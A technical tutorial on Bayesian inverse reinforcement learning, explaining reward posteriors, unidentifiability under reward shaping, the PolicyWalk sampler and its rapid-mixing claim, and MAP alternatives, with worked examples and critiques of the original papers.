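# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a probability distribution over rewards from behaviour

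## Why the inferred reward is uncertain, and how Bayes' rule applies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or an animal looking for food. IRL describes the agent's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in or to each action it can take there. It assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998, although control engineers had long studied much the same question as inverse optimal control, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

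People usually infer a reward function because they find it hard to write one down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, distance from pedestrians and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently state how much weight each factor should get. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying those weights.

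While most IRL methods return a single reward function, Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior, which represents the learner's beliefs before seeing any behaviour, and updates it on the observed behaviour to get a posterior. Russell has since argued that AI systems should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do, and Bajgar and colleagues see Bayesian IRL as one way to do this.

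### Rewards, policies and Q-values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $R$ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone and others on the next state too, but $R(s,a)$ is enough for most purposes here. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted reward.

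A forager stands at a bush. Picking the berries gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Walking on to a tree gives a reward of 0, but at the tree the forager can pick fruit for a reward of 2 or go home for 0, and either choice ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the fruit is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the forager at the bush, so walking on is better than picking the berries.

The numbers 1 and 1.8 are optimal Q-values. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

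$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action, its Q-value, is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the agent might reach. Computing Q-values from rewards means solving all these equations together, because each Q-value depends on later ones. The reverse calculation takes only one subtraction per state and action. This difference greatly affects how much computation the methods in later sections need.

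### From behaviour back to reward

The inverse problem is to infer an MDP's reward function $R$ from demonstrations $D$, a list of states and the actions that the demonstrator took in them. The rest of the MDP is known, except sometimes for its transition probabilities.

The inferred reward is uncertain for two reasons. First, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the learner usually has only a small set of demonstrations, which many rewards could have produced. Second, different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so some uncertainty remains however long the learner watches. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

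*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which introduced the Bayesian approach, gives an example with four states. The demonstrator keeps returning to one state, where the preferred action leads at random to that same state or to either of two others. The reward may be in the state itself, or it may be in one of the other two, which the demonstrator reaches by returning. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that a single reward function would misrepresent what such data can support.

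To weigh rewards against each other the learner needs a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward behaves. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the choice becomes closer to optimal. The forager at the bush, whose options differ in value by 0.8, walks on 69% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 5. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is not exploring to learn the environment, and that the policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them treat the actions as independent given the reward, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the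 probabilities of its individual actions.

This is a substantive assumption about people, and there are alternatives. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe three equally good routes between two places, where two of the routes share their first turning. A demonstrator who chooses action by action, as in the formula above, takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because of where the roads fork. Ziebart and colleagues prefer a model in which equally good routes are equally likely. They fitted both models to GPS records of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model. The difference is statistically significant but small. Nearly all the work described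 below uses the action-by-action model or something close to it.

### The posterior, and why the transition probabilities drop out

Bayes' rule combines the prior $p(R)$ with the likelihood $p(D\mid R)$, the probability of the demonstrations if $R$ were the true reward:

$$p(R\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}$$

Strictly speaking, the likelihood should cover everything in the record, including where the demonstrator started and where each action led. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the transition terms. With the starting state included as well, the likelihood is

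$$p(D\mid R)=c\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

where $c$ is the probability of the starting state times the probability of every transition that followed. Whether a gust of wind blows the forager off the path has nothing to do with what the forager likes, so $c$ does not contain $R$. The denominator $p(D)$ is the average of $p(D\mid R)$ over the prior, so it carries the same factor $c$, and the two cancel. What remains is the product of action probabilities times the prior, rescaled so that the total probability is 1.

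The environment still affects the inference after the cancellation through $Q^*$, which depends on the transition probabilities, since the value of an action depends on where it leads. The terms cancel only if the learner treats those probabilities as fixed, so a learner who also had to infer them would have to keep the terms.

As an example of Bayes' rule, suppose there are two candidate rewards, A and B, and one state with two actions, left and right. Under A, the Q-values are 1 for left and 0 for right. Under B, they are reversed. The learner assigns A and B equal prior probability, then observes the demonstrator go left three times and right once.

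With β = 2, a demonstrator with reward A goes left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88. The four actions then have probability 0.88³ × 0.12, or about 0.081, under A, and 0.12³ × 0.88, or about 0.0015, under B. The ratio is about 55 to 1, so with equal priors the posterior probability of A is 0.98. Each left multiplies the odds for A by $e^{\beta}$ and each right divides them by $e^{\beta}$, so the odds after these four actions are $e^{\beta(3-1)}$. With β = 0.5, the odds are only $e^1$, about 2.7 to 1, and the posterior probability of A is 0.73.

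So the same four actions can be strong evidence or next to none, depending on how reliable the learner takes the demonstrator to be. That is meant fairly literally: on the scale by the statisticians Kass and Raftery that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reproduces, odds of 55 count as strong evidence, while anything below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". More data closes the gap, slowly. If A is true, the learner needs about three actions on average to reach a probability of 0.98 when β = 2, and about 33 when β = 0.5. (The case where the learner has β wrong is the subject of a later section.)

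### What unlimited data cannot settle

In that example, enough data would identify the true reward. Suppose we add a third candidate, C, with Q-values of 11 for left and 10 for right. Compared with A, C multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the Boltzmann formula by $e^{10\beta}$. This factor cancels, so A and C predict exactly the same behaviour, and no record of lefts and rights can distinguish them.

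The simplest way to get such a pair in an MDP is to add a constant to every reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as "background" reward that the agent receives whatever it does. In a task that never ends, a bonus of 1 per step raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, and doesn't change any choice. In a task that ends, the bonus can change behaviour. If the forager earns it only during the trip, then she collects it twice on the longer trip to the tree, which makes walking on more attractive. The shift is undetectable only if the forager keeps receiving the bonus after the trip ends.

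Constant shifts are a special case of something much larger. Potential-based shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent receives extra reward on entering a state with high Φ and loses it on leaving. In the discounted sum along a path, the intermediate terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every action's Q-value in state $s$ therefore falls by Φ(s), and the Boltzmann formula gives the same action probabilities when all the Q-values in a state change by the same amount.

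For the forager, set Φ to 10 at the tree and 0 elsewhere:

| Choice | Original reward | Original Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick berries at the bush | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk on to the tree | 0 | 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Pick fruit at the tree | 2 | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Go home from the tree | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The two foragers behave identically because the gap between the options is 0.8 at the bush and 2 at the tree under both reward columns. Their rewards are still very different, since the first forager likes fruit, while the second likes walking to trees but dislikes being there.

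*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced shaping, proves that shaping always preserves the optimal policy. It also shows that the only other kind of change that is safe in every environment is multiplying rewards by a positive number. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). With β known and unlimited data, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and, only if rewards depend on the next state, shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its expected value unchanged. If the learner sees recorded paths and not the policy itself, it also cannot determine rewards in places the demonstrator can never reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*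 (2026) extends a closely related result from finite MDPs to continuous states and actions, where nearly the same ambiguity remains, consisting of shaping and the rewards in places the demonstrator never goes.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping can change the reward in one independent direction for every state. In a never-ending task with 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function therefore has 400 degrees of freedom, and perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's behaviour determines only 300 of them. Assuming that reward depends on the state alone, as Ramachandran and Amir do, removes most of the ambiguity, because most choices of Φ would make the reward depend on the action. Even under this assumption, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the learner can't determine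 that constant.

A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals less about the reward than a Boltzmann demonstrator, who sometimes makes errors. Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much, and Skalse and colleagues show that it is compatible with a correspondingly larger set of rewards. The Boltzmann demonstrator's errors show how much better one action is than another, because the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the difference in their Q-values. This holds only if the demonstrator's errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

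The inference also depends on β. The formula contains β and $Q^*$ only as a product, and doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, so a learner who does not know β can halve it, double the rewards and predict the same behaviour. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) make the same point about two-player games, where an observer cannot tell a highly rational player with little at stake from an erratic one with a lot at stake. The data determine only the product of β and the reward's scale, so one of the two must be assumed or estimated separately. Virk and colleagues assume that the reward's scale is known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead describes estimating a person's β on a task where the reward is already known.

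Along these directions, the posterior is the same as the prior. If two rewards give every possible demonstration the same probability, the data cannot change their relative odds. Suppose the learner's prior for each of the forager's four rewards is an independent bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5. That prior favours the original column of the table over the shaped one by about 124 to 1, because the shaped rewards are much larger. After a million observed trips, the ratio is still about 124 to 1. If the learner reported with great confidence that the forager likes fruit, that confidence would come from the prior.

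*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the general result more carefully. Given whatever the data do determine, the distribution of everything else is the same before and after seeing the data, for any dataset. The learner can still learn about the rest indirectly if the prior links it to what the data determine. For instance, if the learner is certain that every reward lies between −5 and 5, the shaped column is impossible from the start, and each fact learned from the data about gaps between Q-values narrows the range of Φ that would keep the rewards within those bounds.

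Observing the agent under different conditions can help identify the reward when more data from the same conditions cannot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents who receive a bonus for acting randomly, a close relative of the Boltzmann model. They proved that watching such an agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. In the forager example, the original and shaped rewards lead to different behaviour when γ is lowered to 0.5. Under the original reward, the berries and the walk are worth 1 each, so the forager is indifferent. Under the shaped reward, the walk is worth 9 − 0.5 × 8 = 5, and at β = 1 the forager takes it 98% of the time.

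The same calculation shows that the ambiguity can do harm when a learner uses the inferred reward under changed conditions, where it may lead to badly wrong actions. In the environment where the demonstrations took place, both columns of the table lead to the same actions, so a learner who only wants to act well there can use either.

### One reward or many

Methods that return a single reward have to break these ties by some rule. Some use a margin. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, proposes choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, and Abbeel and Ng look repeatedly for the reward under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The other well-known rule is maximum entropy. Among the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, Ziebart and colleagues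 choose the one with the highest entropy, and then fit one set of reward weights by maximum likelihood. Their model assigns probabilities to paths given the reward, not to rewards. Unlike the posterior, neither approach shows how many other rewards would have done as well.

This may not matter if the only goal is good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's true reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and it applies to the environment in which the demonstrations were given.

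Ramachandran and Amir describe two uses for the posterior. One is learning the reward itself, for example to model animal behaviour or to let a poker program estimate its opponent's reward. The other is apprenticeship learning, where the learner uses the posterior to choose its own policy, called the apprentice policy. Both uses require computing with the posterior, which has no formula outside a few special cases, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it with an algorithm they called PolicyWalk.

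## PolicyWalk, the first sampler for reward posteriors

PolicyWalk needs a prior over rewards, and Ramachandran and Amir offer several. They assume the reward depends only on the state. In most of their priors, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Hand-designed priors

A learner who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max. Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a flat prior over all real numbers for a learner who doesn't want to specify a range, but this fails in the never-ending tasks they study. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so under a flat prior the posterior is constant along an infinite line. It therefore can't be rescaled to total 1, and it has no mean.

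For tasks where most states hardly matter, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior centred on zero. The Gaussian penalises the square of each reward and the Laplacian its absolute value. A reward of 4 in one state therefore has the same prior density under the Laplacian as a reward of 1 in each of four states, but under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the density of the four small rewards is $e^{6/\sigma^2}$ times as high. This makes the Laplacian better suited to a task with a few important states.

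For planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. But the formula they print is symmetric, so it puts half of its probability in the upper half of the range. With 100 states, the learner would expect about 50 to have high rewards. A Beta distribution weighted toward low rewards would match their description better.

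Their last prior drops independence. They designed it for adventure games, in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure and a list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Neighbours often have similar rewards, since the door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, expresses this:

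$$p(R)\propto\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. With the signs as printed, a negative J makes neighbours tend to agree, and H raises or lowers the overall level of the rewards. The rewards need a bounded range, or the expression grows without limit.

### Mean, median or maximum

The best single reward function to report from the posterior depends on how errors are penalised. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and the posterior median minimises expected absolute error. The most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is appropriate when all errors are equally bad, whatever their size. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior if the demonstrator acts optimally and the learner knows the whole policy. They prefer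 the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest peak may represent the rest of the distribution poorly.

A learner who wants to act has a different aim, which is low regret. Regret is the return of the optimal policy minus the return of the policy the learner follows, both under the true reward. Here too the mean turns out to be what matters. For a fixed policy π, the values of all the states together are

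$$V^\pi(R)=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$$

where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The value of a state is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, in which each weight is the expected discounted number of visits to a state. Averaging over the posterior passes straight through a weighted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s,R)]=V^\pi(s,\mathbb{E}[R])$$

The optimal policy for the mean reward maximises the right-hand side in every state at once, so it also maximises the left-hand side. Expected regret from state $s$ is $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s,R)]-\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s,R)]$, and its first term does not depend on π. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore minimises expected regret from every starting state, and also any sum of these regrets with non-negative weights.

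Ramachandran and Amir go further by collecting the regrets from all the states into a vector, measuring its size with a p-norm, and claiming that the same policy minimises the expected size for every p. The argument above proves this for the 1-norm, which adds the regrets up, but a small example shows that the claim is false for other norms.

Suppose rewards A and B are equally likely. In state 1, going left is better by 2 under A, and going right is better by 1 under B. In state 2, going left is better by 3 under A, and going right is better by 4 under B. On average, it is best to go left in state 1 and right in state 2.

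| Policy | Regrets under A | Regrets under B | Expected sum | Expected 2-norm | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in 1, right in 2 (best for the mean reward) | 0 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right in both | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The second policy has a larger total regret, but it makes both of its mistakes under the same reward, and the 2-norm and the maximum count two mistakes together for less than two apart. This does little practical damage, since expected regret is usually what people want to minimise. (A learner who wants protection against bad outcomes has other reasons to depart from the mean reward, and a later section covers them.)

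### How PolicyWalk moves

Ramachandran and Amir estimate the posterior mean by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. PolicyWalk modifies GridWalk, a method they take from Vempala's survey of geometric random walks. It places a grid with spacing δ over the space of reward functions and moves from point to point:

1. Pick a random grid point as the current reward, and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration. This planning algorithm alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to any action that looks better under them.
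2. Propose a neighbouring point by raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the proposed reward.
4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, π has stopped being optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π.
5. Move to the proposed reward with probability min(1, P(new)/P(old)), where P is the posterior. Otherwise stay put. Then go back to step 2.

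The average of the rewards visited, counting a stay as another visit, estimates the posterior mean.

Step 5 is the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule, which makes the walk spend time at each point in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose one of two neighbouring points is three times as probable as the other. The walk is equally likely to propose a move in either direction, but it accepts every move to the more probable point and only a third of the moves back. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent only when the walk spends three times as long at the more probable point. The rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the learner never has to compute $p(D)$.

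The forager example from the previous section illustrates one step. Her current rewards are 1 for berries and 2 for fruit, and she has made one trip, in which she walked on to the tree and picked fruit. The walk proposes lowering the fruit reward to 1. Walking on is now worth 0.9, less than the berries, so the old policy fails the test in step 4 and policy iteration switches the action at the bush. With β = 1, the probability of the trip falls from 0.61 under the old reward to 0.35 under the new one, so under a uniform prior the walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.57. If she had made the same trip four times, the acceptance probability would be 0.11.

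PolicyWalk saves computation in steps 3 and 4. For a known policy, the Q-values are linear in the rewards, so changing one state's reward by δ shifts each Q-value by a fixed multiple of δ. New planning is needed only when the policy changes, and Ramachandran and Amir expect it to take only a few rounds because the new optimal policy usually resembles the old one.

Choosing the spacing δ involves a trade-off. Bajgar and colleagues explain that large random jumps are mostly rejected, while small ones produce samples that closely resemble each other, and that both waste computation.

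### The rapid-mixing theorem

A random walk gives good samples only after the effect of its starting point has faded. Ramachandran and Amir state that this happens quickly in PolicyWalk. With N states, a uniform prior and R_max of order 1/N, they claim that the walk's distribution gets within error ε of the posterior in $O(N^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps.

They rely on a result by Applegate and Kannan about sampling a density on a cube. Log-concave densities, whose logarithm is a concave function, are easy to sample because they have a single peak and fall away steadily from it. Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, bound the time that a grid walk of this kind needs for such densities. Applegate and Kannan allow the logarithm to fall short of concavity by some amount, here called $b$. Their bound on the number of steps is

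$$O\big(N^2d^2L^2e^{2b}\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $d$ is half the width of the cube and $L$ limits how fast the logarithm can change. The shortfall $b$ sits in an exponent, so the theorem depends on keeping it small. Ramachandran and Amir bound it by $2\beta N R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, taking the number of observed actions to be equal to N. If R_max shrinks like 1/N, this bound stays constant as N grows.

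In their proof, Ramachandran and Amir use $\beta\sum Q^*(s,a)$, summed over the observed actions, as the logarithm of the posterior, and drop "the normalizing constant". But the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is not constant, because it contains the Q-values of all the actions, which change with the reward. Without it, the formula favours rewards that make Q-values high in general, when it should compare the chosen action with the alternatives. The earlier candidates A and C, with Q-values of 1 and 0 and of 11 and 10, predict identical behaviour, yet after four observed actions the shortened formula favours C by a factor of $e^{40\beta}$. Worse, no Q-value falls when a reward rises, so the shortened posterior peaks where every state has reward R_max, whatever the demonstrator did.

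This gap in the proof can be repaired. With $k$ actions and the denominator restored, the log-probability of each observed action stays within $2\beta\gamma R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ of $-\log k$. The same reasoning then gives a value of $b$ at most twice as large, so the order of the bound does not change.

The second problem cannot be repaired this way. Restricting rewards to small values changes the inference, because the likelihood depends on β times the reward. Ramachandran and Amir say this is no real restriction, since one can scale the rewards back up after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy, but scaling at that stage does not undo the effect on the inference. If β = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, then with N = 10 states two actions can differ in value by at most 1.8, so the demonstrator picks the better one at most 86% of the time. With 1,000 states the difference is at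 most 0.018, and the demonstrator picks the better action less than 51% of the time. The model then treats the demonstrator's choices as nearly random, so each observed action provides almost no information about the reward.

Raising β in proportion to N makes the demonstrator competent again, but then $b$ grows with N and the bound grows exponentially. Even in the flat case, Ramachandran and Amir's formula gives $b = 20$, so the constant $e^{2b}$ is about 2 × 10¹⁷. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) studies a different random walk, and its bound also grows exponentially with the departure from log-concavity. These bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that PolicyWalk is slow on informative data, but the theorem gives no useful assurance that it is fast. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the remark that reward posteriors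 typically have several peaks, since a log-concave density has only one.

### What the original experiments found

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from independent Gaussians. They used two kinds of demonstrator. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, which they stopped just short of the optimal policy. The other maximised its expected reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly too few to cover the whole task. With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk produced rewards closer to the true ones and policies with lower regret than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

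Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann formula, and the rewards were not drawn from the uniform prior, so the result suggests some tolerance for wrong assumptions. The regret comparison is more informative than the distance between reward functions, because that distance also depends on the reward's scale and additive constant, which behaviour does not determine.

They also checked the posterior itself on an MDP with 16 states. They generated many rewards, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted the rewards of two states against each other. They did the same with the samples from PolicyWalk, and the two plots looked very similar. This is the most direct test of the sampler in the paper, but it covers two states of one small problem, and they compared the plots by eye.

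To test the Ising prior, Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior recovered rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors. So knowing which states resemble each other can help recover rewards, at least when the prior's designer knows how the games work.

### The case for the most probable reward

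Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue against using the posterior mean as the reward estimate. The mean averages over every reward function, including the infinitely many under which the demonstrator's actions were mistakes, so it can lead to a policy that contradicts the demonstrations.

They give an example with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the optimal policy always chooses the first action. The learner is shown the optimal action in every state and has to infer only the two end rewards, which are known to be between 0 and 1. If the posterior mean is used as the reward, the optimal action in the leftmost state is to stay there, which is wrong. The MAP reward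 gives the right action in every state. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean gives the wrong action in two states, while the MAP reward still gives the right action in all five.

The Gaussian version of the example favours MAP somewhat, because the prior's maximum is exactly right before any data arrive. Choi and Kim centre the priors on the true values, 0.1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Cutting these wide curves off at 0 and 1 leaves their peaks at the true values but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54.

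The example is also consistent with the mean-reward theorem. Choi and Kim show that a set of linear inequalities defines the rewards that make a given policy optimal, so these rewards form a convex region. If the posterior lay entirely inside that region, its mean would too. The mean falls outside only because the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes and leaves some probability on rewards under which the demonstrator erred. The disagreement is therefore largely about β. If the learner believes that the demonstrator is unreliable, it should sometimes overrule a demonstrated action. Otherwise, it should use a higher β, which moves the mean back towards the region.

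MAP also connects Bayesian IRL to older work. Choi and Kim replace the likelihood with $\exp(\beta f(D;R))$, where $f$ scores how well a reward fits the data. Different choices of $f$ and prior then turn five earlier algorithms into MAP estimation:

| Earlier algorithm | What $f$ measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's, from sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's estimated value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
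| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same gap, or its square | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | Smallest advantage of the optimal policy over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the trajectories under the maximum entropy model | Uniform |

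The table shows which rewards each method implicitly favours when several fit. Not all of these methods are fully Bayesian, because most of their scores are not the logarithm of a probability distribution over demonstrations. A posterior built from such a score would have a peak, but its width would have no clear meaning.

Choi and Kim search for the maximum by following the gradient of the posterior, which they prove exists almost everywhere. The method can stop at a local maximum. Like PolicyWalk, it skips planning when an earlier policy is still optimal. Storing old results for this check made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

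They tested it on gridworlds, maps of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The learner inferred one weight for each block of cells from 10 trajectories of 50 steps. These results compare the mean from MCMC with MAP under the same likelihood, averaged over 10 datasets, and lower is better throughout:

| Grid and number of weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Lost value, mean | Lost value, MAP |
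|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24×24, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32×32, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32×32, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 24×24, 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24×24, 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32×32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32, 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

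Choi and Kim conclude that MAP was consistently better on both measures, but this holds only for the Gaussian prior, which generated the weights. Under the uniform prior, MAP recovered the weights less accurately in all four cases and lost more value in one of them.

The Gaussian results are a little odd. When the prior and likelihood are correct, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, so MAP should not have beaten it on weights. Perhaps the sampler had not converged, or the Boltzmann model did not fit the demonstrator. Chance might also explain the differences in weight error, which are small.

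The gradient method's advantage in speed is clearer. MCMC took much longer to converge, and Choi and Kim report no MCMC results with 576 or 1,024 weights, though the gradient method still worked at those sizes.

In a simulated car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights, an expert who liked speed reached the goal in 20 steps on average. The policy from the MAP reward took 25 steps, and the policy from the posterior mean took 33. Both estimates put the weight on speed at about 0.3, when the true weight was 0.1. The posterior mean's estimate was slightly higher, so its car spent longer driving fast around the track.

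### A joint prior on rewards and policies

All of these methods fix β in advance. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) puts a prior on the reward and, for each reward, a prior on the policies that a person with that reward might follow. In the paper's experiments the policy is always a Boltzmann policy, so the prior on policies amounts to a gamma prior on β. The learner infers β and the reward together. The data determine only the product of β and the reward's scale, so the priors have to separate the two, and here much of the separation comes from limiting rewards to the range 0 to 1.

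The sampler in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* draws a whole new reward and a new β from the prior each time, rather than walking on a grid, and then accepts or rejects them. Since the proposals already follow the prior, the acceptance rule should use only the likelihood ratio, as it does in an early preprint of the paper. The algorithm printed in the final version also divides by the prior, which would cancel the prior's influence. This makes no difference for the rewards in the experiments, because their prior was uniform, but it would remove the prior on β. Drawing from the prior also becomes inefficient as data accumulate, because fewer random rewards fit the data.

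Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran 100 trials on random MDPs and 100 on random mazes, with Boltzmann demonstrators of varying reliability. The policy their learner derived from the inferred reward outperformed the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. This is possible because the learner can infer what the demonstrator was aiming for and then pursue it without the errors. The test conditions favoured the method, since the demonstrators and the rewards both came from the families the learner assumed.

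Their version of Ramachandran and Amir's method, which replaced the grid walk with ordinary Metropolis-Hastings sampling, did not beat the demonstrator on average. They blame its restrictive prior, but the acceptance rule they give uses the likelihood without its denominator, which they call an "ad hoc" choice and probably the method's weakest point. The result may therefore be due more to the missing denominator than to PolicyWalk itself.

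Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that the sampler's starting point mattered more than anything else they tried, which bears on the rapid-mixing theorem. When they started the sampler from the answer of Ng and Russell's algorithm, as Ramachandran had suggested to them, it improved on that answer only slightly. Other starting points generally did worse. A rapidly mixing walk would no longer depend on its starting point, so 10,000 samples were probably too few for this version, although they report having checked that this number was enough.

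### Concentrating on states near the demonstrations

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, found that PolicyWalk is also slow because it infers a reward for every state, even though demonstrations often cover only a small part of the environment. Changing the reward of a state far from the demonstrations hardly affects the posterior, so the sampler accepts nearly every such proposal. The reward estimates for those states drift, and the sampler spends much of its time on them.

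Michini and How modify the sampler to propose changes mostly where there is evidence. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, gives each state a relevance score between 0 and 1 based on its similarity to the demonstrated states. The sampler picks a state at random and proposes a change to its reward with probability equal to its score. States with low scores keep their starting value, which is the most probable one under the prior. They also add a cooling schedule, which raises the ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that grows over time, so the walk stays closer to the peaks of the posterior as it proceeds.

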